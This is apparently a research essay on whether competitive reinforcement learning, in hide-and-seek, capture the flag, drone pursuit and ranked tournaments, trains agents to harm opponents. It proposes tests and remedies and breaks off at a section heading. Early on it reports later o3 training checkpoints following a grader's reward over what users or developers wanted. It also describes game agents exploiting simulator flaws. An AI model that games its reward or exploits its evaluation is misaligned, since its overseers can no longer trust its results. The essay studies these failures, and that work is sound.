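Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organizations, introduces trait selection decomposition, a way of measuring which pressures in training make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. A reward-seeking agent works out what will score well and does that, whatever the task. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis, that reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training is diverse enough. In the model, the diversity required grows roughly as a power of the initial rarity.

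The evidence from trained systems is mixed, and all of it concerns language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run and taught each that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. The later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find it.

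None of this work is about harming opponents, so what follows is inference. Training on varied tasks favors general strategies over habits suited to one task, because every task reinforces a general strategy. If all the tasks are contests, they all reinforce "make the other side lose", but they also reinforce "win" and "get reward". If the mixture also includes tasks in which both sides do better by cooperating, trying to make others lose reduces reward in those tasks, while seeking reward still works. The mixture should therefore favor agents that harm others only when doing so increases their own reward. Such agents could still harm opponents in a contest, but they would do it for reward rather than out of spite.

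The teams that play hide-and-seek, capture the flag and Dota 2 each trained on a single game, though the maps sometimes changed. The theory predicts that such teams will develop specialized habits, and it gives little reason to expect any general motive.

### Teams and outgroups

People are much more often willing to seriously harm members of a rival group than to harm people in general. Macé and colleagues mention the hypothesis that zero-sum competition between human groups selected for this hostility, perhaps with help from kin selection, in which a trait spreads because it benefits relatives who share it. As a machine learning equivalent, they suggest training agents in groups, possibly with some analogue of relatedness, where resources are scarce or selection depends on how well one group does relative to another.

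Team games fit this description fairly well. The simulated footballers come closest, because each player's teammate was its clone and its opponents were usually different agents. A change to the network that helped its copies at the expense of other agents would improve both teammates' results.

Kinship can't explain any harm that agents learn to do to their opponents in self-play. When a Dota 2 team plays the latest version of itself, the same network controls both sides, so the opponents are as closely related to the team as its own members are. The agents can still learn to harm the other side because the training method credits each side's actions with that side's reward.

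In self-play and population training, the opposing side is also not a lasting group. An opponent may be a copy of the player, or may become its teammate in the next match. A human outgroup stays the same for years and can be recognized by its language or territory. A game agent could more plausibly learn a response to a role, that of whoever is on the other side at the moment. If it did carry hostility out of the game, we would expect to see it more where something marks other agents as opponents. The analogy with human groups gives a reason to look for such hostility but is too loose to show that it exists.

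### Why rankings reward harm

Competition can reward harm even in a game that isn't zero-sum. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld considers tournaments of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a repeated game in which two players can both do well by cooperating. In his version, a player occasionally gets a chance to make its opponent lose 100 points, without losing any itself and without the opponent noticing. A player that cares only about its own points has no reason to do this, but one that wants a high place in the ranking always does, because the loss may drop the opponent below it. It would even give up a few of its own points to do so.

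Suppose agents A, B and C are on track to score 50, 52 and 45 points, and A can give up 1 point to make B lose 4.

| | A's total | B's total | C's total | A's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leaves B alone | 50 | 52 | 45 | second |
| A harms B | 49 | 48 | 45 | first |

If A's reward is its total, harming B costs it a point. If the reward is for coming first, harming B wins the tournament.

The size of the incentive depends on the number of competitors. Suppose each of n agents receives its own score minus the average score of the others. Spending a to cost one rival b changes its reward by

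−a + b/(n − 1),

so the harm pays whenever b is more than n − 1 times a. With two agents any b greater than a is enough, with five it has to be more than 4a, and with forty more than 39a. The reward thus has spite of strength λ = 1/(n − 1) towards each rival built into it. Oesterheld makes the same point about rankings in words. With two entrants the contest is fully zero-sum, and in a large field a randomly chosen opponent is unlikely to be a serious rival. He adds an exception for a large field in which only two entrants can realistically win. Their meetings are effectively zero-sum if they can recognize each other. He guesses that the problem is minor in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, which offer few cheap ways to hurt anyone, and could be worse in richer games.

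Ranking agents against each other in mixed-motive games changes the argument about proxies. In a purely zero-sum match, an agent never has to choose between its own side's score and the other side's loss, so training can't favor a preference for the other side's loss. In a mixed-motive game, a ranked agent faces that choice repeatedly and is rewarded for choosing harm. It might still harm others only to improve its rank, but it would have had practice at giving up points to make others worse off, which ordinary football doesn't provide. If competitive training does produce spite, relative scoring in games where both sides could have gained seems a more likely source than zero-sum play, though no experiment has compared the two for this purpose.

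### Remedies and their costs

The direct remedy for a ranking is absolute scoring, in which each agent's reward depends only on its own points. Macé and colleagues recommend selecting agents this way when the agents interact during training. Absolute scoring is harder to use in competitions, because entrants care about prestige and a prize proportional to points would pay people just for entering. The Cooperative AI Foundation post therefore proposes splitting the entrants into two groups. Each entrant plays only against the other group and is ranked only within its own. If A and C are in one group and B is in the other, making B lose 4 points does not improve A's rank, and the point A gives up to do so can only hurt it.

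Under this arrangement, each entrant meets about half as many opponents, so the organizers learn less about how good it is. Outsiders could also undo the arrangement by running all the published strategies against one another and announcing an overall winner. The organizers could publish less to prevent this, but other researchers would then learn less about which strategies came close.

Absolute scoring changes nothing in football, because a team's own score is already the other team's score with the sign reversed. The next remedy on the list, giving agents some reward for benefiting others, does not help there either, since partial regard for opponents leaves the best play in a zero-sum game unchanged. It does work on a reward like the one for Dota 2. An agent rewarded for the difference between the two payoffs prefers 2 for itself and 0 for the other player to 3 for each. Adding α times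 the other player's payoff makes the equal outcome worth 3α and leaves the harmful one at 2, so the agent prefers the equal outcome only when α is above 2/3. A developer could also change the game itself, for example by giving the highest reward for a win that leaves the loser with something.

More drastically, developers could replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same abilities. But they adopted competition because it supplies endless new challenges that nobody has to design, and a replacement would have to do the same. Macé and colleagues make an exception for *debate*, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth, because it relies on the opposition between them. They also suggest searching for situations that provoke conflict and penalizing spiteful behavior in them. Developers would then have to distinguish spite from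 justified punishment, and no good tests for this exist yet. Macé and colleagues concede that someone would have to show that such changes don't make the agents significantly less capable.

Macé and colleagues worry that an agent without spite may be easier to exploit. In the division of 10 points, removing the responder's spite lowers the smallest offer it will accept from 3.33 to almost nothing, and a proposer with this information could take nearly everything. They still think that reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm, because the proposer may lack this information or may have fixed its offer in advance. They also expect their remedies to matter most for AI systems whose goals have already gone wrong, and a poor deal for such a system is of little concern. In a zero-sum match, removing a team's spite gives its opponents nothing extra to exploit.

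## Observed play: hide-and-seek agents that disarm and confine opponents

The argument that competition could produce spite comes with no experiments, so the evidence has to start with how trained teams behave in matches. Baker and colleagues describe this most fully. Their hide-and-seek agents learned to take tools away from the other team before it could use them, and in a variant of the game they learned to push their opponents into a corner and wall them in. Both acts look hostile, but whether they went beyond what the game rewarded depends on the rules.

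### The rules

One to three hiders play one to three seekers in a simulated world with three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and walls and rooms whose layout changes each episode. An episode is a single game of 240 time steps. For the first 96 steps (40%), the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the world. The team reward of +1 for staying hidden or −1 for being seen applies at each of the remaining 144 steps, so a perfect game for the hiders gives each of them 144 points and each seeker −144. An agent that strays too far outside an 18-metre square receives a penalty of −10.

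The agents are spheres that can move, grab nearby objects and lock objects in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, so once the hiders lock a ramp, the seekers can't move it. The reward is not based on boxes, ramps or locks.

A single network controls every agent on both sides, and its input includes the role it will be rewarded for. In a different system, described in *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining* (2026), one policy played tag as both pursuer and evader, and after about 40,000 rounds its distribution of speeds and directions differed clearly between the two roles.

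### Six stages

Training went through six stages, each a response to the one before. The episode counts below are running totals.

| Stage | Episodes | What the agents learned | Effect on the other team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | from the start | Hiders flee and seekers chase | None beyond the chase |
| Fort building | about 25 million | Hiders lock boxes together or against walls and stay inside | Protects the hiders |
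| Ramp use | about 100 million | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | Defeats the hiders' protection |
| Ramp defense | about 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them before building | Takes the ramps from the seekers |
| Box surfing | about 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort | Defeats the hiders' protection |
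| Surf defense | later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Takes the boxes from the seekers |

Box surfing works because an agent can push itself along even when it is not touching the ground, and if it holds the box beneath it, the box moves too. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defense to be the last stage, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had not known the environment allowed some of these strategies.

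The hiders learned one way to protect themselves and two ways to disarm the seekers. Disarming took teamwork, and teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes than a single hider. Each extra hider added less than the one before, although the number of boxes available limits how many a team can lock.

Teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time before locking every box. Baker and colleagues think this is probably why the hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered surf defense. If so, the smaller teams were disarming their opponents less than they needed to.

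### Whether the disarming was needed

The direct test would be to stop trained hiders from touching the ramps and see whether they still scored as well. Baker and colleagues do not report this test, but several of their comparisons are relevant.

The timing of the hiders' tactics is what we would expect if they disarmed the seekers because it helped them win. By about 25 million episodes, the hiders could move and lock objects. For the next 75 million or so they built forts, and none of the reported strategies involved the ramps. Once the seekers had learned to use ramps, the hiders took only another 10 million episodes to learn to remove them. They learned to lock all the boxes only after the seekers had started surfing on them. A general preference for depriving opponents of things fits this timing less well, because it could have appeared earlier.

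The hiders' behavior also depended on whether they had an easier way to win. With one agent on each side and no walls, they ran away using boxes as movable shields, and training never got beyond two stages. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behavior, describes an early version of the game with no boundary around the play area. The hiders picked up a wall and ran backward with it forever, and they always won. The researchers then enclosed the area and added the penalty for leaving it. The hiders left the seekers' tools alone while they could win by escaping, and learned to disarm the seekers only after these changes.

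When the hiders removed ramps, they used whatever method the environment allowed. In a simpler version with one fixed room, agents could not lock ramps, so the hiders pulled the ramp into the room with them and blocked the doors with boxes. Dharna and colleagues recount another case, in which hiders exploited a flaw in the physics simulation to push ramps out through the wall of the play area. This had a practical advantage over locking the ramps, because a seeker could still use a locked ramp at the edge of the area to climb onto a box.

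The trained hiders also coped fairly well with more ramps than they had encountered before. When Baker and colleagues raised the number from two to three or four, the hiders' reward fell only gradually. The hiders had probably learned to deal with ramps in general, although the researchers measured reward here, not how many ramps the hiders locked.

A weakness of the timing evidence is that agents may leave an opponent alone because they have not yet discovered how to do anything else. During training, a second network called a critic estimates each agent's future reward, and in the standard setup it has information about the whole world. When Baker and colleagues limited the critic to what the agent could see, agents trained with the same computing budget never got past ramp use. The hiders in those runs never took the ramps away, which was not a sign of restraint. Ramp defense could also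 have come late in the standard runs because it was hard to find. Still, the short gap between ramp use and ramp defense suggests that the hiders learned the defense at least partly because they needed it.

### Walling in the opponents

Baker and colleagues also tried games with food. In one, the hiders earned extra points by eating food in the middle of the area while out of the seekers' sight, and they learned to build their fort around the food. In another, each piece of food disappeared when eaten and a new one appeared elsewhere in a central square. When the square was a fifth of the area's width, the hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square after about 45 billion samples of play. When it was a sixth of the width, they needed 15 billion. When it was a quarter of the width, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. In all these games, the hiders built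 walls around themselves or the food.

The *food protection game*, which has no hiding, turned out differently. Three hiders and two seekers share an enclosed area with seven long boxes and 50 food pellets scattered over a large central square. Whenever a seeker collects a pellet, every seeker gets +3, every hider gets −3, and the pellet disappears permanently. The game lasts 200 steps. Only the hiders can move during the preparation phase, which is the first 100 steps, and the hiders cannot move during the last 60. After the preparation phase, hiders lose a point when they get too close to the outer wall, a rule meant to keep them near the food.

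After about 70 billion samples, the hiders had learned to trap the seekers in a corner instead of building the large fort over the food that the researchers had hoped for. During the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move, the hiders looked for them. Two hiders pushed the seekers into a corner of the area while the third followed at a distance. The third then quickly fetched a long box and began a barrier, leaving the other two a way out. The hiders used two long boxes to make the barrier secure. Baker and colleagues write that the behavior was "completely surprising to us".

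They then varied the penalty for being near the wall, and the hiders trapped the seekers every time.

| When the penalty applied | Samples before the trap appeared | How the hiders did it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 35 billion | One hider stayed inside the trap with the seekers |
| After the preparation phase | 70 billion | The hiders left before the trap closed |
| Throughout the game | 140 billion | The hiders stayed near the center and used a long box to push the seekers |

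This does not seem to have gone beyond what the rules rewarded. The hiders could lose up to 150 points, 3 for each of the 50 pellets, but lost none while the seekers were shut in a corner away from the food. Fencing off the food would have meant enclosing a large space with only seven boxes, whereas a corner already has two walls. The rules could also explain the second box, since the hiders could not move during the last 60 steps to repair a barrier that gave way.

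The rules also made the trap unusually easy to set. The seekers could not move for half of the game, so they could not learn to dodge. In ordinary hide-and-seek the seekers also cannot move for 96 steps, yet trapping them is not among the six stages, probably because it takes more work than building a fort. One fort hides a whole team from every seeker, while a trap requires the hiders to first find and move as many as three seekers. In both games, the hiders seem to have built whichever enclosure took less work. If they had valued confining seekers for its own sake, we might have expected some sign of it in the original game too, although Baker and colleagues trained the two sets of agents separately.

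A hider that acts only to maximize its own score will give up a few points to save many pellets, so the trap's survival under the penalties doesn't show determination. When the penalty applied throughout, the hiders found a way to move the seekers without going near the wall themselves, as agents simply minimizing their losses would.

A more informative experiment, which Baker and colleagues do not report trying, would put trained hiders in an area with no food. If they still pushed the seekers into a corner, they would be doing harm for no gain, though perhaps only out of habit.

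### Five tests without opponents

To find out what the agents had learned in general, Baker and colleagues trained the hide-and-seek network on five new tasks. They compared it with a network that started from random weights and one that had first trained to seek out unfamiliar situations.

| Test | Task | Result for the hide-and-seek network |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Report how many of six boxes went each way behind walls | Slightly worse than the exploration-trained network |
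| Lock and Return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from Blueprint | Put boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as the random start, but slightly slower to learn |

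Networks taken from later stages were better at remembering and finding their way. On Lock and Return, the stage-six network did 20% better than the stage-one network. But on the two building tasks, a stage-one network, which had not yet learned to use tools, did about as well as the later ones. This is odd because the later networks had practiced building shelters for hundreds of millions of episodes. OpenAI concluded that the agents clearly could move objects precisely but could not use that skill in other contexts without a lot more training. Baker and colleagues suspect that the network stores its skills in a tangled form that is hard to reuse.

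None of these tests measured conduct toward other agents, because the agent was always alone. The researchers set the inputs that normally describe other hiders to zero. They also reset the network's final layer before each task, which would have disrupted any habit of grabbing ramps or pushing others. The tests therefore show how quickly a network learns something new. To test whether conduct toward other agents carries over, researchers would have to leave the network intact and put another agent in the room. The poor transfer of building skills is only a weak reason to doubt that the corner trap would appear in other settings, since pushing whoever is nearby may carry over much more easily than building a shelter.

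### Later teams that hunt and trap

In *AgentGarten*, Chi, Miao and colleagues (2026) reran hide-and-seek with a pretrained AI model that controlled its character by writing short programs and wrote notes for the next round after every five games. One hider prepared the scene, then one seeker took over. Hiders were building shelters by round 4 and seekers were climbing ramps by round 10. The 2019 agents needed about 25 million episodes to build shelters and 100 million to climb ramps, but the figures are not directly comparable because the newer agents already knew what ramps and walls were for. Chi and colleagues describe hiders blocking an entrance and seekers getting over walls, but do not mention hiders taking ramps away. The rerun may have been too short for that, since the 2019 hiders learned to do it only after seekers had mastered ramps.

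Most recent work on teams that confine an opponent concerns drones. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained three simulated drones carrying nets to catch a fourth, equally agile drone that was also learning. All three pursuers received a reward when any one of them made a catch. The strongest pursuers caught the strongest evader within ten seconds in 88.4% of episodes.

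The evader lost points for approaching the edge of a central zone, while the pursuers could fly there freely. The pursuers learned to exploit the evader's avoidance of the edge. They split up, drove it toward the edge, blocked its ways out and closed in. This resembles the corner trap, but it lasts only seconds and leads directly to the catch that the game rewards.

The pursuers rarely surrounded the evader completely. More often, one made a fast first attempt while the other two approached slowly, ready to try again if it missed. Gavin and Bronz suggest that the pursuers had less need to encircle the evader because the small zone already left it few places to go. As in hide-and-seek, the team seems to have restricted its opponent about as much as the catch required.

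In other studies, the design of the task accounts for even more of what the pursuers do. In *Online Planning for Multi-UAV Pursuit-Evasion in Unknown Environments Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained drones in simulation with a shared reward for capture, then flew them in the real world. The evader followed a fixed rule that pushed it away from pursuers, obstacles and walls, so a pursuer could steer it just by flying near it. Designers can also assign agents the job of misleading the other side. In *Policy Gradient with Self-Attention for Model-Free Distributed Nonlinear Multi-Agent Games*, Sebastián, Montijano and colleagues (2025) tested their method on simulated and real robots in pursuit games. They illustrate the problem they study with a contest in which one team's stated aim is to confuse the other side's scouts. If agents trained for that role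 deceived their opponents, they would be doing what the designers had asked for.

*AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained drones for a duel that, like hide-and-seek, scores visibility. The pursuer was rewarded for keeping a single evader close and in view, and the evader for getting away or out of view. The arena had nothing to lock or carry off, so the evader exploited the pursuer's slow turning instead. In simulation, it learned to dash behind the pursuer and then circle outside its field of view. The same kind of flanking appeared when two real drones flew the learned policies.

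When the evader spun rapidly, the pursuer in that study sometimes kept its distance, which made the evader easier to keep in view. The reward also included a heavy penalty for coming within 1.2 metres. There is no need to assume that the pursuer was considerate or, by the same reasoning, that the hiders who built the corner trap were cruel.

### From conduct to motive

Observers can tell from play whether a team disarms or confines its opponents, when in training it began to do so, how its members divide the work, and whether they do it more where it gives them an advantage. Inferring a motive is much harder, because different processes can produce the same move.

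In *AMBUSH* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), some pursuers hide behind obstacles while others drive a faster evader toward them. The researchers designed this ambush themselves, though to a spectator it might look more calculating than anything the net-carrying drones did. A planning program chooses who hides and where, and the learned part only helps it rank the options faster. We know why these pursuers herd the evader because we can read the plan. When a policy is learned from reward, there is no such plan to read, and we cannot tell from the herding alone what the network represents.

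Counting events can only partly replace watching them. Baker and colleagues tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked, and these figures changed as new strategies appeared. But they warn that such measures can be ambiguous. For example, the total distance a box moved does not show its direction, so a hider that drags a box to its own fort and one that drags it out of a seeker's reach could produce the same number.

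Crashes in the net-carrying drone study raise the same problem in a more serious form. Gavin and Bronz gave neither side a reward when its opponent crashed, to discourage agents from forcing crashes. Yet pursuers that had trained only against a scripted evader crashed in 84.3% of their episodes against the strongest learned evader, compared with 11.9% against the scripted one. The evader may have learned to provoke crashes. It had some incentive to, since it lost 10 points if caught and a crash ended the episode before that could happen. But an evader that was just very hard to follow would cause the same crashes, and Gavin and Bronz attribute them to pursuers that had adapted too closely to one predictable opponent.

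A change to the rules might settle the matter, though more footage would not. Researchers could retrain the evader under a rule that replaces each crashed pursuer with a fresh one and continues the chase, so that a crash no longer saves the evader. If the pursuers still crashed as often, the crashes were probably a side effect of agile flying. If they crashed much less, the original evader had probably been causing crashes because it benefited from them.

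## Inside the agents: learned rewards and representations in capture the flag and simulated football

Besides watching a team play, researchers can examine the rewards its agents learned from and the activity of their networks. Jaderberg and colleagues did both for capture the flag, in a 2018 preprint that led to a 2019 paper in *Science*. They found that the reward for tagging an opponent doubled during training, even though agents survived in the population only by winning. The designers had made tagging rewarding for every agent from the start, so the increase does not show that the agents learned to like attacking the other side.

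### Thirteen rewarded events

In capture the flag, two teams of two play for five minutes, either in a maze of rooms and corridors or in open, hilly country. A player scores by taking the flag from the opponents' base and carrying it home, but the capture counts only if its own team's flag is at its base. Players carry a gadget that tags opponents. A tagged player drops any flag it is carrying and reappears at its own base after a delay. The dropped flag returns to its base immediately if a player from the team that owns it touches it, but if an opponent touches it first, the opponent picks it up. A team therefore recovers a stolen flag by tagging the carrier, and it cannot score until the flag is back.

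Each agent received a small image of the scene 15 times a second and made 4,500 decisions in a match. Agents rewarded only for the final result learned nothing, so Jaderberg and colleagues rewarded or penalized 13 kinds of event. The table also gives the default points for these events in Quake III Arena, the commercial game on which the environment runs.

| Event | Sign chosen by the designers | Default Quake points |
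|---|---|---|
| Agent captures the flag | + | 6 |
| Teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| Agent picks up the flag | + | 1 |
| Teammate picks up the flag | + | 0 |
| Agent returns its own team's flag | + | 1 |
| Teammate returns its own team's flag | + | 0 |
| Agent tags an opponent who has the flag | + | 2 |
| Agent tags an opponent without the flag | + | 1 |
| Opponent tags the agent, who has the flag | − | 0 |
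| Opponent tags the agent, who has no flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents capture the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents pick up the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents return their flag | − | 0 |

### Selection by winning

Training worked on two levels. On the lower level, each of the 30 agents used reinforcement learning to increase its own *internal reward*, a weighted count of the 13 events. The weights differed between agents. At the start, the weight on event i was

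wᵢ = εpᵢ,

where pᵢ is +1 or −1, following the signs in the table, and ε is a random number between 0.1 and 10. One agent could therefore start with many times as much reward for a tag as another.

On the upper level, where only match results counted, the program compared agents by their estimated chances of beating each other and replaced weak ones with altered copies of stronger ones. A copy took over the stronger agent's network, reward weights and learning settings. Each copied reward weight then had a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%, and the agent played 1,000 games before it could change again.

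Early in the 450,000 training games, the agents gave a large weight to picking up the opponents' flag. Later that weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for the opponents capturing a flag both doubled. These magnitudes are relative, so part of the increase may come from other weights shrinking.

The designers chose which events carried a reward or a penalty, and evolution could change only the size of each. DeepMind told general readers that the agents learned from a single signal per match, whether their team had won, but that describes only the upper level of training. A mutation multiplied a weight by 1.2 or 0.8. Four increases roughly double a weight (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), but no number of decreases can bring it to zero or below. The reward for tagging could therefore shrink but never become a penalty, and none of the 13 events rewarded an agent for leaving an opponent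 alone.

The reward for tagging most likely grew because agents with a larger one learned to win more often. The way they discounted future rewards suggests why. Each step of delay reduced a reward's value by 1%, so a reward 20 seconds (300 steps) away counted for only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of its full value. If a tag prevents a capture that would have come 20 seconds later, the penalty for captures gives the agent almost no credit for the tag. A direct reward for tagging makes up for this. A larger reward would then help agents learn a useful action, whether or not they came to value the opponent's setbacks.

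The high reward for tagging could also have spread by accident, because an agent that copies a better one copies everything, and the reward may just have come with a good network. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, checked for this kind of accident in a simulated football game by repeating the training from three random starts. A setting that evolves the same way each time probably affects performance, and in football a learning rate evolved this consistently. The same test on the tagging weight would show whether its doubling was more than luck.

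Jaderberg and colleagues describe the doubled weight as the reward for tagging an opponent, but two of the 13 events fit that description, tagging an opponent who has the flag and tagging one who doesn't. A larger reward for tagging flag carriers would be easy to explain, because those tags bring stolen flags back. It would be more interesting if the agents had come to value tagging opponents without the flag, though that also helps their team by taking a defender or an attacker out of play for a while.

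A reward weight is not a preference of the finished agent. The network receives its most recent reward as an input, but it doesn't choose actions by looking up the value of a tag. It may have learned only to react quickly to opponents in its sights.

### Rewards that do not cancel

The match result is zero-sum, but the agents' internal rewards were not. If one agent gets 2 for tagging an opponent and the opponent's weights give it a penalty of only 0.5, the tag adds 1.5 to their combined reward. Under the default Quake points, the tagger gains 1 or 2 and the tagged player loses nothing, so two opponents who kept tagging each other would both collect points without bringing either team closer to winning.

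The agents therefore had incentives that winning alone would not have given them. For example, an agent whose reward is 2 for a tag and 1 for picking up a flag may choose the tag when the flag would have helped the team more. Selection works against reward weights that make agents lose matches, but it does little to discourage tags that don't affect the result. An agent whose team is three captures ahead with five seconds left is still rewarded for tagging an opponent on the far side of the map. We should expect agents trained like this to do some unneeded harm, which would not be evidence of spite.

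This also limits what researchers can learn when an agent tags an opponent even though doing so lowers its chance of winning. The agent might only be following its internal reward. To rule this out, a tester would need the agent's 13 weights and would have to find it tagging in situations where tagging was a poor choice even under those weights.

### Camping and tagging in play

To see what the agents did with these rewards, Jaderberg and colleagues cut recorded matches into two-second pieces and had a program sort them into 32 types of behavior. Three of these types changed noticeably during training. *Opponent base camping*, in which an agent waits in the other team's base, appeared early. Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base became more common again towards the end, as the penalty for opponents' captures grew.

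Agents that camp in the opponents' base may be harassing opponents, who reappear there after being tagged, or just waiting to take the flag, which returns there too. The timing favors the second explanation, since agents discovered camping early, when the weight on picking up the flag was large. Knowing what campers did when a flag and a returning opponent were both in reach would help. Human players camp too, and their overall mix of behaviors was closest to that of agents after 200,000 games, less than halfway through training.

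The agents were much better than people at tagging. They succeeded in 80% of their valid attempts, compared with 48% for human players. After an opponent came into view, the agents took an average of 258 milliseconds to attempt a tag, and people took 559. For successful tags, the averages were 233 and 627 milliseconds.

Another of Jaderberg and colleagues' experiments comes closer to measuring whether the agents tagged more than necessary. Without retraining the agents, they randomly cancelled some of their tags and recorded how often the agents still beat a team of scripted players of medium skill. As tagging accuracy rose from 40%, a little below the human level, to the agents' usual 80%, their win rate rose from 90% to 100%. In a similar test, slowing successful tags to an average of 375 milliseconds made no difference, but at 448 milliseconds the win rate fell to 85%. Agents that had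 practiced with these handicaps might have done better.

Cancelling tags reduced the agents' chance of winning, so their tagging as a whole was not needless harm. But the agents still won nine matches in ten with half their usual accuracy, so many individual tags may have made no difference to the result. The cancelled tags were chosen at random. Cancelling only tags on opponents without the flag, or only tags made once a team was safely ahead, would be a better test of whether some tagging was excessive.

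To test whether the agents won only because they reacted faster than people, DeepMind later trained agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds, comparable to the reaction times of people who play video games. Strong human players won 21% of their matches against these agents, and intermediate players won 12%. The delayed agents tagged about as often as people did but did more with the flags, so their better results didn't come from tagging more. Tagging at a human rate doesn't prove that every tag was needed, because people may also tag more than they have to.

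In a tournament for 40 experienced players, the organizers randomly mixed people and agents as teammates and opponents without telling players which was which. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. This is evidence about teamwork, but an agent could be an excellent teammate and still be needlessly rough on opponents.

### What the network knows about an opponent

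Jaderberg and colleagues also examined the agents' networks with *probes*, simple classifiers trained to answer a question about the game from the network's internal activity alone. If a probe succeeds, the activity contains the answer in an accessible form. The researchers used 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an opponent holds the agent's flag. They asked each question about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which makes 200 features. They trained the probes on 4.5 million game situations.

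Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" situation above a random "no" situation, so guessing gives 50%. The researchers probed an untrained network for comparison, because even random connections preserve some information about the input. The agents' networks contained more of the 200 features as training went on.

A single artificial neuron was enough to indicate each of a few features of the game. One responded when an opponent was holding the agent's flag, and another when a teammate was holding the opponents' flag. Jaderberg and colleagues counted a neuron as selective if a simple threshold on its activity correctly showed whether the feature was present more than 97% of the time, over 100 matches against scripted players. How demanding this test is depends on how often the flag is away. If opponents held it only 10% of the time, always answering "no" would be right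 90% of the time.

The researchers then measured which parts of the image most affected the neuron for a stolen flag. In one example, it was most sensitive to the opponent carrying the flag. Two steps later, it was sensitive to both opponents. After another two steps, when the carrier had been sent back to base and the flag had been returned, it was sensitive to the on-screen information, which includes the flag's status. The neuron seems to track a threat to the flag using both the opponents and the game's display.

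A team trying to get its flag back needs this information, whatever its other goals. Finding the information with a probe also doesn't prove that the network uses it. To test that, researchers could force the neuron on while the flag was safe and see whether the agent went after opponents. If it did, that would show that the neuron triggers the chase, but the agent might still chase only to protect its flag.

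The network's estimate of its own future reward is a more promising source of evidence for a motive. Jaderberg and colleagues found that this estimate was sensitive to the sight of flags and of other players. A rise when the agent tags someone would mean little, because tags earn reward. But none of the 13 events rewards an agent when a teammate tags an opponent. In the last second of a match, such a tag can no longer lead to later rewards, so an estimate based purely on expected reward should not rise. If it rose anyway, the network might have learned to treat an opponent's setback as good in general. It might instead have misjudged the time left, so a tester would have to check that the estimate accounted for time correctly in other situations.

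### A setting called "vengefulness"

The scripted players, or bots, that Jaderberg and colleagues used for comparison are easier to inspect. They came with Quake III Arena and do not learn. In a manual on editing them, Mr Elusive (2000) explains that each bot has a file of characteristics for different skill levels. The settings in the capture-the-flag experiments include "aggression", "vengefulness", "self-preservation" and "camper".

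The vengefulness setting of these bots, a number between 0 and 1, is a poor basis for comparing them with a learned agent. Jaderberg and colleagues set it to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1 and 1 at the five skill levels, and used the same values for aggression and self-preservation. Stronger bots also aimed better and reacted faster, so nobody could tell from these matches what vengefulness contributed. The setting's name reflects what a programmer had in mind, and only the program's code can show how the number affects play.

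A learned agent has no such setting. Its reward weights are named numbers, but they shape the agent during training, while a bot's settings control its behavior during the match. The bots had a preset tendency to camp, whereas the learned agents came to camp without any reward for it. A labeled setting makes a trait easy to find, but a learned agent could have the same trait without anything in its network that a researcher would recognize as that trait.

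### Capture the flag without opponents

In one test, Jaderberg and colleagues removed the opposing team and had two copies of an agent play *fetch*, in which they collected flags on unfamiliar maps. Most of the agents had trained only on the full game. For comparison, the researchers trained others on fetch itself, rewarding them only for picking up and capturing flags.

| Agents | Average flags per match |
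|---|---|
| Scripted bots | 14 |
| Self-play with the default Quake points | 9 |
| Population training with the default Quake points | 14 |
| Evolved rewards, simpler network | 23 |
| Evolved rewards, full network | 37 |
| Trained on fetch, simpler network | 30 |
| Trained on fetch, full network | 44 |

The full agents scored 37 flags, or 84% of what the same kind of agent scored after training on fetch, so most of what they had learned by competing for flags was also useful without opponents. They had no further training, unlike the hide-and-seek agents in their tests without opponents, and the researchers left the whole network in place, so any habits from competition could still affect their play.

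Such habits might have caused the seven-flag shortfall. An agent that keeps returning to defend its base, or checks corridors for opponents who aren't there, will collect fewer flags. But it might also fall behind because it knows less efficient routes, or has had less practice at sharing the work when nobody interferes. The researchers could distinguish these explanations by measuring how much time each pair spent guarding its base with no opponents present.

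Fetch can't show whether the agents would mistreat a player who was no longer a rival, because the only other player is a teammate. A better test would add two strangers who collect their own flags and cannot take anyone else's, so the agents would gain nothing by tagging them. If agents trained on the full game tagged the strangers and fetch-trained agents did not, that would be evidence that the behavior carried over from the full game. It would not settle whether the agents had a lasting wish to harm or just mistook the strangers for opponents, which would be understandable if the strangers looked exactly like the other team.

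### Two professional testers

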